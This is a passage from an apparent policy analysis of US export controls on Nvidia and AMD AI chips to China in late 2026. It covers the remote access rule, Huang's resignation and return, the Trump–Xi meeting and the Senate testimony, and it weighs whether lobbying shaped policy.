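There were no reports of new licences for Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X in this period. BIS may still have issued some, because US law generally keeps licensing decisions confidential. The fullest public record exists only because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release it. The committee announced the release on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

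The released record stops on 11 May, more than four months before the dinner, but a reader could easily mistake headlines about it, such as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), for news of new approvals.

Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips across 21 applications, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). So the companies may have wanted Washington to approve more, even though Beijing was letting in only a small part of what Washington had already approved. But applicants may ask for more than they expect to sell, so 3.4 million is not a reliable measure of Chinese demand.

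None of the bills that Nvidia and AMD had lobbied on had become law by mid-November. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported for the Associated Press that the House had passed the remote access bill and that senators were considering measures to review chip licences, track chips and make allies match American restrictions. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January lapses and must be reintroduced, so delay can benefit a company that opposes it.

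On 12 November, Trade Representative Greer told CNBC that export controls "are important to us". Investors saw the remark in a one-line post on X, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *USTR Greer signals no softening on export controls for chips* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. also said that Washington was drafting a new export framework for semiconductors, and concluded that the limits on chip sales would stay.

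One line is weak evidence for that conclusion. Huang had also said that he supported export controls, so the line alone doesn't show which ones Greer had in mind. The framework may have been the remote access rule that BIS released four days later, or the wider replacement for Biden's last chip rules that the administration had been promising since May 2025.

### Huang's resignation

Minutes after the post about Greer, news broke that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, president and director. He was alleged to have had affairs with two Nvidia employees and with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed who has suspected ties to Chinese intelligence. He does not believe she is a Chinese asset. He also maintains that the US government never gave him a defensive briefing about her, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate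 testimony* (2026). Officials use such briefings to warn people a foreign intelligence service may be targeting.

Megaspeed's business made this a question of chip policy as well as personal conduct. The company rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, a form of remote access that was largely legal until November. Investigators also suspect it of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips into China.

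The Commerce and Justice departments described the history of the case in a joint statement on 16 November, which Tang summarised. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. Malaysia said in November that it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips.

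By the time of the dinner, the US government had been investigating a former Nvidia customer for about two years. The White House still seated Huang at the leaders' table. The dinner's planners may not have known about the case, or may not have thought it reflected on him. Either way, this is another reason not to treat the seating plan as a considered statement about chip policy.

### How the remote access rule works

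The 2023 rules covered Chinese companies' purchases of chips abroad, but not rentals. A Chinese developer could send its data and programs to a Malaysian data centre, train a model there, and download the result, without any chips going to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on 16 November. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

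The rule works mainly through chip sales. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies also count. If a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence.

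BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, using the same measure it applies to individual chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Leading AI developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold covers any serious training project. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them.

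Data centres already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they risk losing access to American chips in future.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud company could keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

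Other parts of the rule are more lenient. BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, with no presumption of denial. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. ByteDance could presumably keep renting Nvidia chips abroad for TikTok's video feed, but its supplier would need a licence if ByteDance wanted to train a large language model on them.

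Because this is a regulation and not a law, the administration can relax it without asking Congress. For example, the same document formally repeals Biden's last chip rules, less than two years after BIS issued them. That repeal makes little practical difference because BIS never enforced those rules.

The remote access rule could be expensive for Nvidia. Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia, worth more than $3 billion, give an idea of the business at stake. Licensed data centres or customers from other countries may now take up some of that business, so the loss would be smaller than the total. Nvidia probably did not ask for the rule, because it makes the company's customers apply for permission to serve some of their biggest clients.

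### Why the rule came in November

The rule was probably not a response to the scandal. It appeared four days after Huang's resignation, and officials could hardly have written such a long and technical document in that time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls it "long-awaited". Commerce Secretary Lutnick had complained about remote access three weeks before the dinner, and the House had voted to restrict it in January.

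The scandal may still have affected the timing. Morrison Foerster's lawyers pointed out that BIS released the rule while the world was paying attention to chip smuggling and Congress was expected to investigate. They also thought some provisions came as a surprise, which would fit with officials rushing to finish or toughen the draft.

There was also a fight inside the administration. In the week of Huang's resignation, Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is part of Commerce, then announced the new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually credit their own regulations to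 other departments. BIS may have been trying to avoid blame for the contents, or Bessent may have insisted on the credit.

Trump offered a different explanation for the delay over Megaspeed. On 16 November he suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If he was right, diplomatic concerns were enough to delay government action against one of Nvidia's customers, without pressure from Nvidia. Someone who knew only that the restriction came late could easily mistake this for successful lobbying.

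### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule. He met Xi on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) previewed the meeting and gave the chip scandal and the split in Trump's cabinet as background.

The meeting lasted about an hour and was friendly. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, for The Straits Times, that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump said he would ask Xi to buy more from American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something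 easy.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports remarks by Xi on trade, drugs, migration, fraud, Taiwan and the risks of AI, but none on chip controls. The Chinese government had a fresh reason to complain about the controls, since the new rule restricted Chinese companies on the day of the meeting. Its public silence is a little surprising, but fits what happened in September.

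The two presidents seem to have talked about Huang. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he had just left Xi, who "was saying he's the most brilliant in the world at that business", according to a transcript on ChinaTechNews.com, *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Trump is the only source, and he was defending Huang when he said it. If his account is true, Xi praised Nvidia's former chief executive and Xinhua did not include this in its account of Xi's remarks. That would make it more plausible that the presidents also discussed Nvidia in September without either government reporting it.

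No agreement on chips followed the dinner. On 20 November, after returning from Asia, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed". The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS News, took him to mean that the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. The remote access rule had been in force for one day, and existing services had almost three months to apply for licences, so when Bessent spoke the rule had not yet changed what Chinese companies could use.

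Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip limits to strain relations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Nvidia's halt and Huang's return

On 17 November, Nvidia announced a halt to its licensed H200 shipments and a new board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

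Nvidia made its own decision to halt shipments, and US policy on the H200 had not changed, although the timing made the halt look like part of a government crackdown. A company spokesperson said that Nvidia had stopped despite having approvals, and three days later BIS was still defending its January rule on H200 sales. Beijing was refusing to let most of the shipments in at the time.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. Trump quickly took credit, saying he had "convinced" the board (ABC News, *'I made the deal'*, 2026). He said the directors had first asked him for an assurance on national security (Stanciuc, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return*, 2026). He also said the government did not regard Huang's return as a security risk, and called it essential for the company and the economy (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, *Trump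 claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, NPR, 2026).

This is the clearest benefit that Huang got from his relationship with Trump after the dinner, and it did not directly involve sales to China. Trump may have exaggerated his part, since he has an interest in being seen as the man who rescued Nvidia. But the board had good reason to want Trump's assurance, because Nvidia needs licences from his government and a chief executive whom Washington distrusted would have been a serious handicap.

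The episode may also have weakened Huang as a lobbyist. Before November, he needed licences from Trump, who in turn needed a successful businessman to show off to visitors. Now Huang also owed Trump some thanks for his job, and any favour the administration did for Nvidia would attract more suspicion.

### The Senate hearing

Huang testified at a three-hour public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, exactly a year after he met privately with its Republican members. House members had interviewed him behind closed doors two days earlier, and had interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the day before the hearing.

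Huang apologised for falling "short of the standards expected of everyone at Nvidia". Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that national security "is still being jeopardized" and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. Other members wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors and Lutnick, who was due to appear on 17 December.

Huang acknowledged for the first time that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He attributed this to a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those on, so a server may change hands several times after Nvidia has been paid. Nvidia can therefore earn money from a chip that ends up in China whether or not it knows where the chip is going. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia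 CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that some senators accused Huang of lying about the company's sales in China.

Trump publicly cleared Huang ten days before the hearing, telling CNBC that a "very thorough investigation" had shown bad judgment but nothing wrong, according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*. Yet during the hearing he posted that the federal investigation into Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important. The post implies that the investigation was not over, so Trump's earlier verdict is weak evidence of what it will find. That verdict could also make it awkward for officials who answer to him to reach a different one.

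The senators also asked Huang about his relationship with Trump. Before the scandal, critics of that relationship mostly worried that Huang was using it to sell more chips. In November and December, the critics also asked what he knew about chips that had gone to China without permission, and whether someone working for Beijing had been close to him. These questions could make his seat opposite Trump and near Xi look worse in hindsight. However, the main reports on the resignation and the hearing do not seem to revisit the dinner, so there is little sign that the scandal changed how people discussed it.

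### What changed for AMD

Very few of the changes were specific to AMD. BIS defines controlled chips by performance, so the remote access rule applies to AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. AMD sells fewer of them, so it has probably lost less business than Nvidia.

Mast's release drew attention to AMD's licences for the MI325X, which is roughly comparable to the H200. AMD responded that it complies with US export controls. There were no reports that it had gained or lost a licence since September, and Su was not involved in any scandal. Ten weeks after the dinner, the rules for both companies were still the same.

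### Looser, tighter or unchanged

The table sorts the events by their effect on what US rules allow companies to sell to China or to data centres that serve Chinese customers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on US rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Greer says export controls are important | Unchanged | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | Unchanged | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 16–19 November | BIS releases the remote access rule, which takes effect | Tighter | Morrison Foerster |
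| 17 November | Nvidia announces that it has stopped licensed H200 shipments | Unchanged, though sales fall | AsiaOne |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Unchanged | Ng |
| 19 November | Mast releases the licensing records | Unchanged | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| 20 November | Bessent says the proper restrictions are in place | Unchanged | PBS News |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | Unchanged | Horsley and colleagues |
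| 3 December | Huang testifies in the Senate | Unchanged | PBS News |

The remote access rule came after the dinner, but the long-running worry about rented chips, the Megaspeed case and Bessent's quarrel with Lutnick explain it better. If Trump had approved Blackwell sales in October, the timing alone would not have shown that the dinner caused that decision. He might have approved them because of something Huang said at dinner, because he wanted a trade deal, or because he had already decided to in August.

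Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, wrote that the change in licensing resulting from the H200 decision of December 2025 "followed months of lobbying from Huang". That wording also gives only the order of events, but in this case there is more evidence of a connection. Huang had argued publicly that China would not accept degraded chips. He then met Trump, who five days later allowed the sale of a better chip, in line with Huang's request. After the state dinner, there is no known request and no decision that would match one.

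Washington's failure to loosen its chip rules is also weak evidence that the companies did not press for looser ones. They may have asked and been refused, or Huang may have used the evening to ask Xi's officials to allow imports of the chips that Washington had already licensed.

Ten weeks without a loosening of chip restrictions is also too short a period to say much about whether Nvidia was pressing for sales. Between April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, and the dinner, it made two major changes in Nvidia's favour: it agreed to license the H20 in the summer of 2025 and allowed the H200 that December. Two changes in about 76 weeks imply roughly a one in four chance of a change in any ten weeks. Nvidia was lobbying for most of that time, and we can only guess at the chance without lobbying. If it were one in ten, someone who was 95% sure before the dinner that Nvidia was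 pressing for sales should still be about 94% sure after ten weeks without a loosening.

In November, the administration kept its H200 policy rather than suspend licences, despite a smuggling scandal, anger in Congress and newly published records of approvals for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Pressure from Nvidia may have helped prevent a suspension, but Trump also had a friendly meeting with Xi to protect, and he had less reason to suspend licences because Nvidia had already stopped shipping the chips.
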